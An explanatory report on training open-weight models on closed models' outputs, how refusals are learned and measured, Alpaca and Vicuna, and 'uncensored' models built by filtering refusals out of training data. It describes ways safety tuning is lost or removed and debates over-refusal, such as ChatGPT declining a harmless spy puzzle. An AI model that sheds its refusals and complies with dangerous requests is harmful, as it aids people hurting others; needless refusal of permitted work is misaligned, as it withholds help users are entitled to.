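# Training Open-Weight Models on the Outputs of Closed AI Systems and Releasing Them Without Safety Tuning

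## How a model is trained on another model's answers, and where refusals come from

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. AI companies do this constantly with their own models, and some sell it as a service. The think tank CNAS notes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that OpenAI, for example, offers customers tools for making custom models this way. Disputes arise when an outsider trains a student on the outputs of a closed model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which people can reach only through the provider's app or programming interface. This often breaks the provider's terms of use, which makes it unauthorized distillation.

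If the developer then publishes the student as an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights (its trained parameters), run them privately and alter them. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* that training on a model's answers can copy its core capabilities without its safety measures. The Forum is an industry body for leading AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the matter, but the technical point still holds because it follows from ordinary training methods.

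### The stages of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's weights to improve those probabilities by some measure. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and recipe for every stage of training in *Olmo 3*.

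In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, much of it from the public internet. The model gains most of its knowledge in this stage, which also takes the most time. Pre-training took about 47 of the 56 days that the institute spent on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may respond to a question with an answer or with three more questions, and it does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

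Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The developer collects requests paired with good replies, and the model learns to reproduce the replies, still by predicting one token at a time. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million such pairs.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, and a grader scores them. For a maths problem the grader can be a short program that gives 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, Ettinger and colleagues had another language model give a score between 0 and 1. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ at the same request $x$, and each attempt gets an advantage

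$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j),$$

where $r$ is the score. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cheaper relative, direct preference optimization, works from ready-made pairs of a better and a worse reply and trains the model to favour the better one.

### Distillation, with and without the teacher's probabilities

The idea is older than chatbots. Bucilua and colleagues used it in 2006 to compress large classifiers, according to the short history in *KDFP* (2026), and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave it its name and its best-known form. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

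$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones begin to count. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities $p_i$, with both models at the same raised temperature, by minimizing the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i ,$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Where correct labels exist, a second term for the labels helps, usually with a lower weight.

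Matching all of the teacher's probabilities helps the student because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. A teacher that reads handwritten digits may give one "2" a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a far smaller chance of being a 7, and do the reverse for another "2". From these probabilities, the student can learn which 2s look more like 3s and which look more like 7s. In Hinton and colleagues' test, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146, but the small network made only 74 when it also learned from the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After one correction to its bias against that digit, the student still identified 98.6% of the 3s in the test. A student that learns from full probabilities can therefore pick up behaviour on cases that its training data never contained.

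For a language model, the classes are tokens, and the same loss applies at every position of a reply. Computing it requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Closed providers do not release these probabilities, so, according to *SODA* (2026), someone distilling GPT-5 or Claude has only the generated text.

The workaround was already there in 2016, in machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had the teacher translate the training sentences, then trained the student on those translations as if a person had written them. With $x$ for the request, $y$ for the teacher's reply, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $p_\theta$ for the student's probability, the loss is

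$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. The formula doesn't use the teacher's probabilities.

A single answer represents only a small part of what the teacher might have written. Kim and Rush estimated that the one translation they kept held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability for German into English. They also pointed out that the loss on replies drawn at random from the teacher equals, on average, the loss against its full distribution over replies. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient, but a developer can make up some of the difference with more samples. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found that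 taking many answers to the same question, up to 16 of them, was an effective way to enlarge a dataset. Its procedure is typical of distillation. The developer chooses questions, collects the teacher's replies, drops duplicates and poor items, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, a teacher whose weights are public, and without reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter student reached 53% on a 2025 mathematics competition. The paper also found that the better model is not always the better teacher, since QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the target benchmarks but produced stronger students.

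CNAS distinguishes four uses of a teacher model, and the openly developed Olmo family contains an example of each. The teacher can write answers for the student to imitate. It can also write reasoning traces, the step-by-step working before an answer, and many closed providers hide their models' traces to prevent this. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote both answers and traces for Olmo 3. A teacher can also clean data, as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did by writing test cases that filtered out faulty programming answers. Finally, it can grade the student's attempts, as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B did during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

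When the teacher is used only for cleaning and grading, the student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote, in which case it has no refusals to copy. It learns the grader's criteria instead. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), GPT-4o scored candidate replies for the earlier OLMo 2 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not on harmlessness.

### Safety tuning, and the protections outside the weights

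Safety tuning trains a model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. It uses the methods described above. The developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples, marks refusals as the better reply in preference pairs, or rewards refusals in reinforcement learning.

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does not take much data. About 4% of the requests in Olmo 3's fine-tuning mix concern safety. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained LLaMA, an early open-weight model from Meta, on the mixture. Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that they checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially with no drop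 on standard benchmarks. With 2,000, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as where to shoot a photo.

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the refusals in that experiment, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the replies to Olmo 3's safety prompts. Refusals are text like any other answer, so a student model learns them if they are in its training data.

A closed service also has protections that a student model cannot copy from the service's replies. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for instance, are separate models that screen for forbidden content, trained on examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed. When a filter blocks an exchange, the person collecting data gets a gap or a stock notice, with little sign of how the filter decided. Providers also control who can use the service. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025)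 lists such access protocols as a separate category of safeguard, and CNAS mentions identity checks and geographic restrictions. Account checks leave no trace in the text of the replies.

A developer who publishes weights can build new filters, but people who run the model themselves can leave them out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this limit for the company's own open-weight models. OpenAI trained the models to refuse and removed some hazardous biological material from the pre-training data, but left other developers to rebuild the "system-level protections" of its hosted products. It acknowledged that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release.

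### How researchers measure refusals

The usual test is to send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. The share it fulfils is called the harmful compliance rate or, in many papers, the attack success rate. It is hard to decide which replies count as compliance. One simple method is to search for stock refusal phrases. For one of their tests, Bianchi and colleagues counted replies that began with "No" or "I am sorry". This kind of search misses refusals that are worded differently and flags some replies that are not refusals, so *SafeSteer* (2026) adds a language model as a judge to correct these errors.

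Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, had two judge models sort each reply into refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. Only compliance counts towards the rate they report. The judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a reply complied, which suggests the labels are consistent, though both models could make the same mistakes.

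Compliance rates from different tests are not directly comparable. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested a small Llama model before training it and found that it complied with 3% of the requests in one benchmark and 27% in another. Small tests are also imprecise. With the 100 requests used in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), a measured rate of 25% has a 95% confidence interval from 17.5% to 34.3%. The rates also measure only a model's willingness to help. Cao and colleagues cut replies off at 128 tokens, which is enough to see that a model has started to help but rarely enough to see whether the help would work.

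### Four ways to end up without refusals

A student model can lack refusals for four reasons, which differ in who acted and whether anyone intended the result.

The simplest reason a model doesn't refuse is that nobody did the safety tuning. The developer takes a base model, trains it on a teacher's answers to ordinary requests, and publishes it. The LLaMA model that Bianchi and colleagues trained without safety examples is one example. It learned to follow instructions, so it follows harmful ones too.

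In other cases the student refused harmful requests at first, but later training weakened the habit. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. One Llama model that had declined to explain how to rob a bank began listing steps after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. It still declined after the same amount of training on school maths problems instead. Budathoki and colleagues found that refusals can also weaken when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Developers can cause this without noticing, since the usual maths and coding benchmarks would not show it.

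To remove refusals from the training data, a developer has to deliberately search the teacher's replies for them and discard them before training the student. The developer may want an "uncensored" model, the open-weight community's name for one that rarely refuses. They may also just be cleaning the data, because a refusal of a reasonable question is a bad example of how to answer it.

The last possibility is that the developer did the safety tuning and the released model refused as it should, but somebody else then altered the weights. OpenAI's model card treats this as something to expect from determined attackers. A safety test of the model as released would not reveal the change, and the altered copy may circulate under a similar name.

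These causes can also combine. König and colleagues weakened the refusals of two teacher models and found that student models could inherit part of the weakness, even though every training prompt was harmless.

### What 500 refusals do

Suppose a developer has collected 50,000 answers from a teacher model, and 500 of them (1%) are refusals. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the loss rewards.

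In one of the 500 refusals, the teacher's reply to a harmful request opens with "I can't help with that." If the student gives this opening a probability of 0.05 before training, the opening adds $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the opening adds about 0.1, a reduction of 2.9. With the same reduction for all 500 refusals, the total loss falls by roughly 1,445, or 0.03 for each answer in the dataset.

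Refusals are a small share of the examples and an even smaller share of the tokens, 0.05% if a refusal is 20 tokens long and an ordinary answer is 400. But the first few words of a response mostly determine whether it refuses or helps, and no example in the set pairs a harmful request with a helpful answer.

Now delete the 500 pairs. The loss no longer has a term for any harmful request, so it rewards neither refusal nor compliance there. Imagine two students that reproduce the other 49,500 answers equally well, one of which refuses every harmful request while the other fulfils them all. Their losses are identical. (If the developer had kept the 500 requests and attached compliant answers, the loss would reward compliance directly. That is a different and more deliberate act.)

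The developer may get either of the two students, depending on where the student started and on generalization, which is how training on some requests changes the replies to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses refusal training this way, using a quantity $K(x', x)$ for how similar two requests $x'$ and $x$ are to the model at a given point in training. An update on one request shifts the reply to another more when the two are similar. Harmful requests resemble one another, so a few hundred examples of refusals can teach the model to refuse many requests that were not in the data. Some innocent requests also resemble harmful ones, so the model starts refusing those too.

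The same logic plausibly applies in reverse. Training on 49,500 examples that all begin by helping may push the student towards helping in general, including with harmful requests to the extent that they resemble the training data. Cao and colleagues' results fit that reading, since everyday instructions look more like a harmful request than a school maths problem does. They also found that the models refused less even though their internal states still held the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier, fitted to each original model's internal state at the end of the request, still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests.

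Keeping the refusals does not guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests either. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples phrased as questions protected less well against harmful requests phrased as instructions. The share of refusals needed is also uncertain. In their tests on models from 2023, safety examples began to have an effect at 0.5% of the data (100 examples) and had a substantial one at 2.4% (500 examples). The 1% here falls between the two.

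How often a student model refuses also depends on what the developer asked the teacher. Bianchi and colleagues noted that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, inherited some of ChatGPT's refusals. A developer who sends only maths and programming problems will collect almost no refusals to filter out. The student in *OpenThoughts* learned only from maths, programming and science questions. On Ettinger and colleagues' safety tests, where higher is safer, it scored 31.6, against 70.7 for the Olmo 3 reasoning model of the same size. The two models differ in many other ways, including their starting points, so the gap cannot be attributed to the missing safety examples alone.

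## Alpaca and Vicuna, the first open chat models trained on OpenAI outputs

At the start of 2023, academics who wanted to study chat assistants had no open model that came close to OpenAI's. In February, Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a capable base model. On 13 March, a Stanford group announced that it had turned LLaMA into an assistant by training it on text from an OpenAI model. This cost less than $600 (Taori, Gulrajani et al., *Alpaca*, 2023).

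### Alpaca

The group started from 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5-generation OpenAI model, and had it write and answer new instructions in the same style. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for under $500, about a cent each. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost under $100.

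Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The instructions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, and the group warned that the test was small. They also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

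Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons. Alpaca inherited LLaMA's non-commercial licence. OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, though it is uncertain whether OpenAI could have enforced that in court. The group also wrote that they had "not designed adequate safety measures", so the model was not ready for general use.

Their only protections were in the public demo, outside the model's weights. OpenAI's moderation service filtered harmful content, and a watermark (a statistical pattern in word choice) made Alpaca's text easier to identify. The group later closed the demo, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said the demo had mostly served its purpose.

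Closing the demo did little to limit access to the method, because the group had already published the 52,000 examples, the code for generating more and the training recipe. It was also asking Meta about releasing the weights. Anyone with a copy of LLaMA could make another Alpaca and run it with no filter. Taori and colleagues had acknowledged this in advance and judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk. A commenter discussing *Alpaca* on the forum LessWrong quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought people did not realize "what a big deal" such cheap fine-tuning was.

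### Vicuna

Seventeen days after Alpaca, a team from several universities released a chat model that had cost even less. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT. Training took a day and cost around $300, or $140 for a 7-billion-parameter version. The team paid nothing for the answers and did not need to query ChatGPT, because ShareGPT's users had already done so. OpenAI's fees and account checks therefore could not hinder this kind of collection.

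The conversations were also better training material than Alpaca's single questions and answers because they ran over several turns and came from real users. The team computed the loss only on ChatGPT's side of each conversation, so the student learned to write the assistant's replies and not the user's messages. The team discarded some "inappropriate or low-quality samples" but did not say whether refusals were among them. Other developers later deliberately removed refusals from similar data before training models on it.

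LMSYS had GPT-4 score several chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement's title claimed "90%* ChatGPT quality", with the asterisk leading to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team also said that GPT-4 was poor at judging coding and maths answers, and that Vicuna was weak at maths and reasoning.

Vicuna's team handled safety much as Alpaca's had. They said they had not optimized the model enough to guarantee safety, and they put OpenAI's moderation filter on the inputs to their demo. Unlike the Stanford group, they published weights right away, and the release did not include the filter.

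### The False Promise study

The 90% figure spread, and with it the idea that closed models would soon have no advantage. Two months later, a Berkeley group, most of whom had just built a similar chat model called Koala, tested that idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained a series of models on ChatGPT's answers, varying the size of the base model (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion) and the amount of imitation data (0.3 million to 150 million tokens).

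Most of the data was meant to cover everything ChatGPT did. It combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. A separate set covered one narrow skill, with 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote on request.

The broad students did well in human ratings but much worse on tests with definite right answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as judge, which casts doubt on the method behind Vicuna's 90% figure. The ratings hardly rose with more imitation data.

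The group used three benchmarks: MMLU, with exam questions from many subjects; HumanEval, with short programming tasks; and Natural Questions, with questions about facts found in Wikipedia. Training on the broad data did not improve the students' scores on any of them, and some scores fell. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA dropped from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Using a larger base model did raise the scores.

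The raters had responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time. The student with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of plain LLaMA's answers to be authoritative in tone, compared with 99% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data. In one example, ChatGPT and a student both explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the student's was entirely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject could easily miss the errors, and the researchers had left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not check them reliably.

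Gudibande and colleagues attributed the result to the limits of fine-tuning, which mostly draws out what a model learned in pre-training. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pre-training set, far too small to teach LLaMA the knowledge it lacked. Training on such data may even do harm by teaching the student model to guess. If ChatGPT has learned who sang a song and the student has not, the loss still rewards the student for confidently giving a name, and over many such examples guessing becomes a habit. Alpaca's invented facts fit this account, although the Stanford group did not test what caused them.

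The narrow data worked much better. After training on the 6,000 factual questions and answers, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 27 on Natural Questions, closing 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT. The 7-billion-parameter student rose from 17 to 22. The researchers concluded that copying one skill is far more feasible than copying a whole model.

### Toxicity and refusals

The student models trained at Berkeley gained little general skill from ChatGPT but did pick up some of its caution. This is closer to the reverse of what critics of distillation often say, that a student gets the teacher's skills without its safeguards.

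Gudibande and colleagues measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, some of which tend to lead a model to write abusive text. The model continues each opening, and Perspective API, an automated classifier from Google, scores the continuation for toxicity. The students' continuations were significantly less toxic on average than the base models', and toxicity fell as the amount of imitation data rose, although nobody had added safety examples for this purpose. They wrote that the student "learns to abstain in a similar fashion to ChatGPT", and attributed this to OpenAI's safety tuning of ChatGPT.

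This measures offensive language. The researchers did not send the student models a list of harmful requests and count the refusals, so the study does not show how often the models comply with such requests. A model can avoid offensive language and still comply, because a toxicity classifier would not mark down a polite, well-organized guide to committing fraud. The study also compared the student models with base models that had no safety tuning, which left plenty of room for improvement.

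Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety behaviour never transfers. It fits the simpler rule that a student model learns whatever is in the teacher's text. The refusals that Bianchi and colleagues noted in models trained on ShareGPT also fit this rule.

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, to teach financial reasoning to an American open-weight model. By their measure, the teacher was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The student became better at finance, but its level of censorship did not change, probably because finance problems give a teacher little to censor. Yu and colleagues work for a firm that builds such finance models, so they have an interest in this result, and political censorship may not behave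 like refusals of dangerous requests. Still, the contrast with the Berkeley students, who learned from broad conversations, suggests that the choice of questions greatly affects what a student inherits.

### What has changed since 2023

The False Promise study was pessimistic about students that start far behind their teacher, but it said that a developer whose base model was as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's persona and behaviour. Open-weight developers have since come much closer to that position. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December. These figures compare finished models, some of which may owe part of their strength to distillation,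 so they don't measure how good the base models were on their own. But a developer training a student today can start with a far more capable model than LLaMA.

Reasoning traces have also made the teacher's text more useful. Alpaca's examples gave the student an answer and little of the work behind it. A long trace gives the student a training signal at every step of the solution, including the checks and corrections, and the student learns to write such steps before answering. It can then use knowledge it already has to solve problems that it could not have answered straight away. Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that a closed model's outputs would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens.

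The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with open weights. Its developer trained smaller models on its reasoning traces. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1's scores with those of four of these smaller models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

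| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its full size. The smallest student is the same size as the GPT-2 model in the Berkeley study, but it still solves 84% of the MATH problems. It does much worse on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Methods for solving maths problems seem to fit into a small model more easily than scientific knowledge does.

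The table does not include the Qwen2.5 models' scores from before they were trained on R1's outputs, so we can't tell from it how much distillation added. Epoch AI estimated that, without distillation, a developer would need several times more pre-training compute to reach the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times more to reach the same MATH scores. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but it calls the evidence "patchy".

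These students were also trained on far more of their teacher's output than the Berkeley ones. Epoch AI puts their training data at about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, some 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. In a footnote to the same article, Epoch AI says that the students had access to R1's token probabilities, which closed providers withhold. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (Hugging Face, 2026) instead describes plain fine-tuning on R1's text, which fits better with a dataset of written examples. If Hugging Face is right, the same method would work for anyone who could obtain a closed model's traces.

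Developers have also made more use of narrow training, the part of the 2023 experiment that worked. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes a student model that used to answer in Thai when asked for Lao. After training on the larger model's translations, it reached 93% of the teacher's score in Lao and kept its ability in Thai. Together AI sells the training service it used, so it is likely to have chosen an example that went well. But Lu (2025) also writes in *On-Policy Distillation* that small models with stronger training often beat larger general ones in the field they were trained for.

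The skills worth copying change quickly. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an earlier article from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was a valuable teacher for agentic tasks because no other model quite matched it at them. Developers could choose from many teachers for maths.

None of this means that a developer can copy a leading model by training on its answers. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have oversold the effect of distilling frontier models. It says that these models' outputs are an excellent way to start a model off on reasoning, but not the main cause of Chinese developers' progress. Lambert also expects distillation's share of the gains to keep shrinking, because more of a model's final performance now comes from reinforcement learning, which follows distillation and takes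 a lot of further work.

Student models still match their teachers more closely in style than in factual accuracy. According to Epoch AI, human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI's mini models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from the larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall.

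## "Uncensored" models trained on data with the refusals taken out

The student models trained at Berkeley picked up some of ChatGPT's caution without anyone planning it. Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, says Alpaca, Vicuna and similar models refuse requests for the same reason. They learned from ChatGPT's answers, some of which were refusals, "like a big brother teaching little brother". Hartford, an independent model maker, wanted to keep the helpful answers and remove the refusals. From 2023 he published two families of models trained on data filtered this way, WizardLM-Uncensored and Dolphin.

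### How Hartford made them

A group at Microsoft built the original WizardLM, an imitation model trained on data from ChatGPT. Hartford took about 70,000 training examples, removed as many refusals and "biased answers" as he could, and trained a base model on the rest, following the original training method as closely as possible. The smallest version used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the same base model Stanford had used for Alpaca, and took about a day to train on four rented data-centre chips. He also released versions with 13 and 30 billion parameters, and an uncensored model related to Vicuna.

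The data contained refusals that few people would defend. In one of Hartford's examples, the user sets a puzzle about a spy hiding the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, and ChatGPT declines because it cannot assist with espionage. But removing every refusal also removes the ones about bombs and drugs. Hartford did not report how often the finished model complied with harmful requests. He suggested asking it for obscene insults, which ChatGPT declines to write, and told readers they would find the model "much more compliant".

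Dolphin used far more data, with a dataset 67 times the size of Alpaca's even after filtering. It was an open version of Orca, a Microsoft method in which the student learns from a stronger model's explanations as well as its answers. The questions came from FLANv2, a public collection of language tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. When Hartford announced the dataset, he put it at about 1 million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from GPT-3.5. On the first Dolphin model's page, he gave the totals after filtering as 842,610 and 2,625,353. That is about a million fewer in all, but he had also removed duplicates and cleaned the data in other ways, so we can't tell how many of the missing answers were refusals.

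Hartford planned to train several base models on this data, including MPT 30B and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. According to Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury in *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, a grant from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made the first version possible. By the third generation, several computing companies were supplying the hardware.

### What the model cards tell users

A model card is the description a developer publishes with a model's files. Cognitive Computations, the group that publishes Hartford's models, warns on the card for the smallest WizardLM-Uncensored that "An uncensored model has no guardrails." The card holds users responsible for what they do with the model, just as they are for what they do with a knife, a gun, a lighter or a car. *WizardLM 30B Uncensored*, a copy of the card for the largest version, explains that the intent was to leave alignment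 out so that people could add "alignment (of any sort)" separately. Hartford uses "alignment" to mean both the refusals and the values behind them.

In the Dolphin card, Hartford more directly advised users to "implement your own alignment layer before exposing the model as a service", since the model would comply with any request, "even unethical ones". He repeated this in *dolphin 2.2 70b* for a later model built on Meta's Llama 2, which he described as suitable for commercial use on the grounds that it was based on Llama 2. His stated reason does not cover OpenAI's terms, which the Stanford group had treated as a separate obstacle to commercial use of Alpaca.

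No one is required to add the missing layer. Ollama, which makes a popular program for running models on a personal computer, distributes a Dolphin model based on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Its default instruction is a single sentence identifying the model as Dolphin, "a helpful AI assistant".

### The case for uncensored models, and the objections

Hartford's bluntest argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." That is a good reason to let people alter a private copy, but a much weaker reason to publish it, because strangers can then use the model to harm people who had no say in its release. A writer in The Strategist, an Australian security publication, also points out that uncensored models are "nearly impossible to monitor" once they run on someone's own machine. Hartford himself calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public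 chatbots to resist dangerous questions, but that protection is easy to avoid if one command can install a model that answers them.

Hartford also objects to the values that student models inherit. He thinks ChatGPT follows American popular culture and has a liberal and progressive bias, and that other countries, religions and political groups "deserve their model". But removing refusals does not add any other group's values, and hardly any culture wants a model that helps anyone who asks to make a bomb. A commenter on Hartford's post asked how he could identify biased answers without introducing a bias of his own. This is a good objection, because refusals are fairly easy to recognize, while whether an answer seems biased depends on the reader.

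Hartford argues that developers should start with an unaligned model and let each group add what it wants. This is technically plausible, since Bianchi and colleagues needed no more than 1,000 safety examples to make a model much more cautious. However, a group that wants its own rules can add them during training and publish only the finished model. Publishing the unaligned version as well gives people who want no rules at all the model they need.

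The complaint about refusals of legitimate requests is better supported. Novelists write about murder and torture, adults write erotic fiction, and people are curious about things they will never do. The spy puzzle shows how badly ChatGPT could misjudge a request in 2023, and Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples made a model refuse harmless questions. But removing all the refusals goes much further than this complaint justifies, since a developer could delete the mistaken ones and keep the rest. That takes more judgement and work, which is probably why a hobbyist working through 70,000 examples didn't do it.

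Such models also have uses in research and policing. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an article by the US radio network NPR published by Michigan Public, gives two examples from Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice: cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, says police could use one to simulate possible attacks. These uses require a model that complies with dangerous requests, but the model doesn't have to be available for public download. A developer can use a login or an application form to limit access to people with a reason to have it.

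Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a free tool for removing refusals, is more concerned about power. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". He also compares AI to a search engine, which criminals will use like everyone else. The strongest reply to his first point is that an open-weight model with its refusals intact already gives the public most of its capabilities. The refusals mainly withhold help with hurting people. Cybersecurity is the exception, since defenders often need the same answers as attackers. Search engines, however, do not coach their users. Hunter describes altered models that respond to a bomb plot with cheerful encouragement, and worries about the effect on someone with no other company. How much such models help people cause harm in practice is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

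On balance, the complaint about over-refusal is the most persuasive of these arguments, but a model with better refusals would address it. Only the argument from ownership and some of the research require a model with no refusals.

### How many there are

Most of these models are on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Three studies have counted them there, and each counted something slightly different.

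In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models by starting from 1,218 they had labelled as uncensored and tracing which models and datasets derived from which others. Three quarters were copies of other models, compressed to fit on ordinary computers. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) used a keyword search and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", so some of those models may never have had any safeguards removed.

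The most recent count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged ones, or 2.4 copies for each original. GPT-5 sorted the repositories, and nobody checked the results by hand. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July. These numbers are all small compared with the more than 2 million models on the site.

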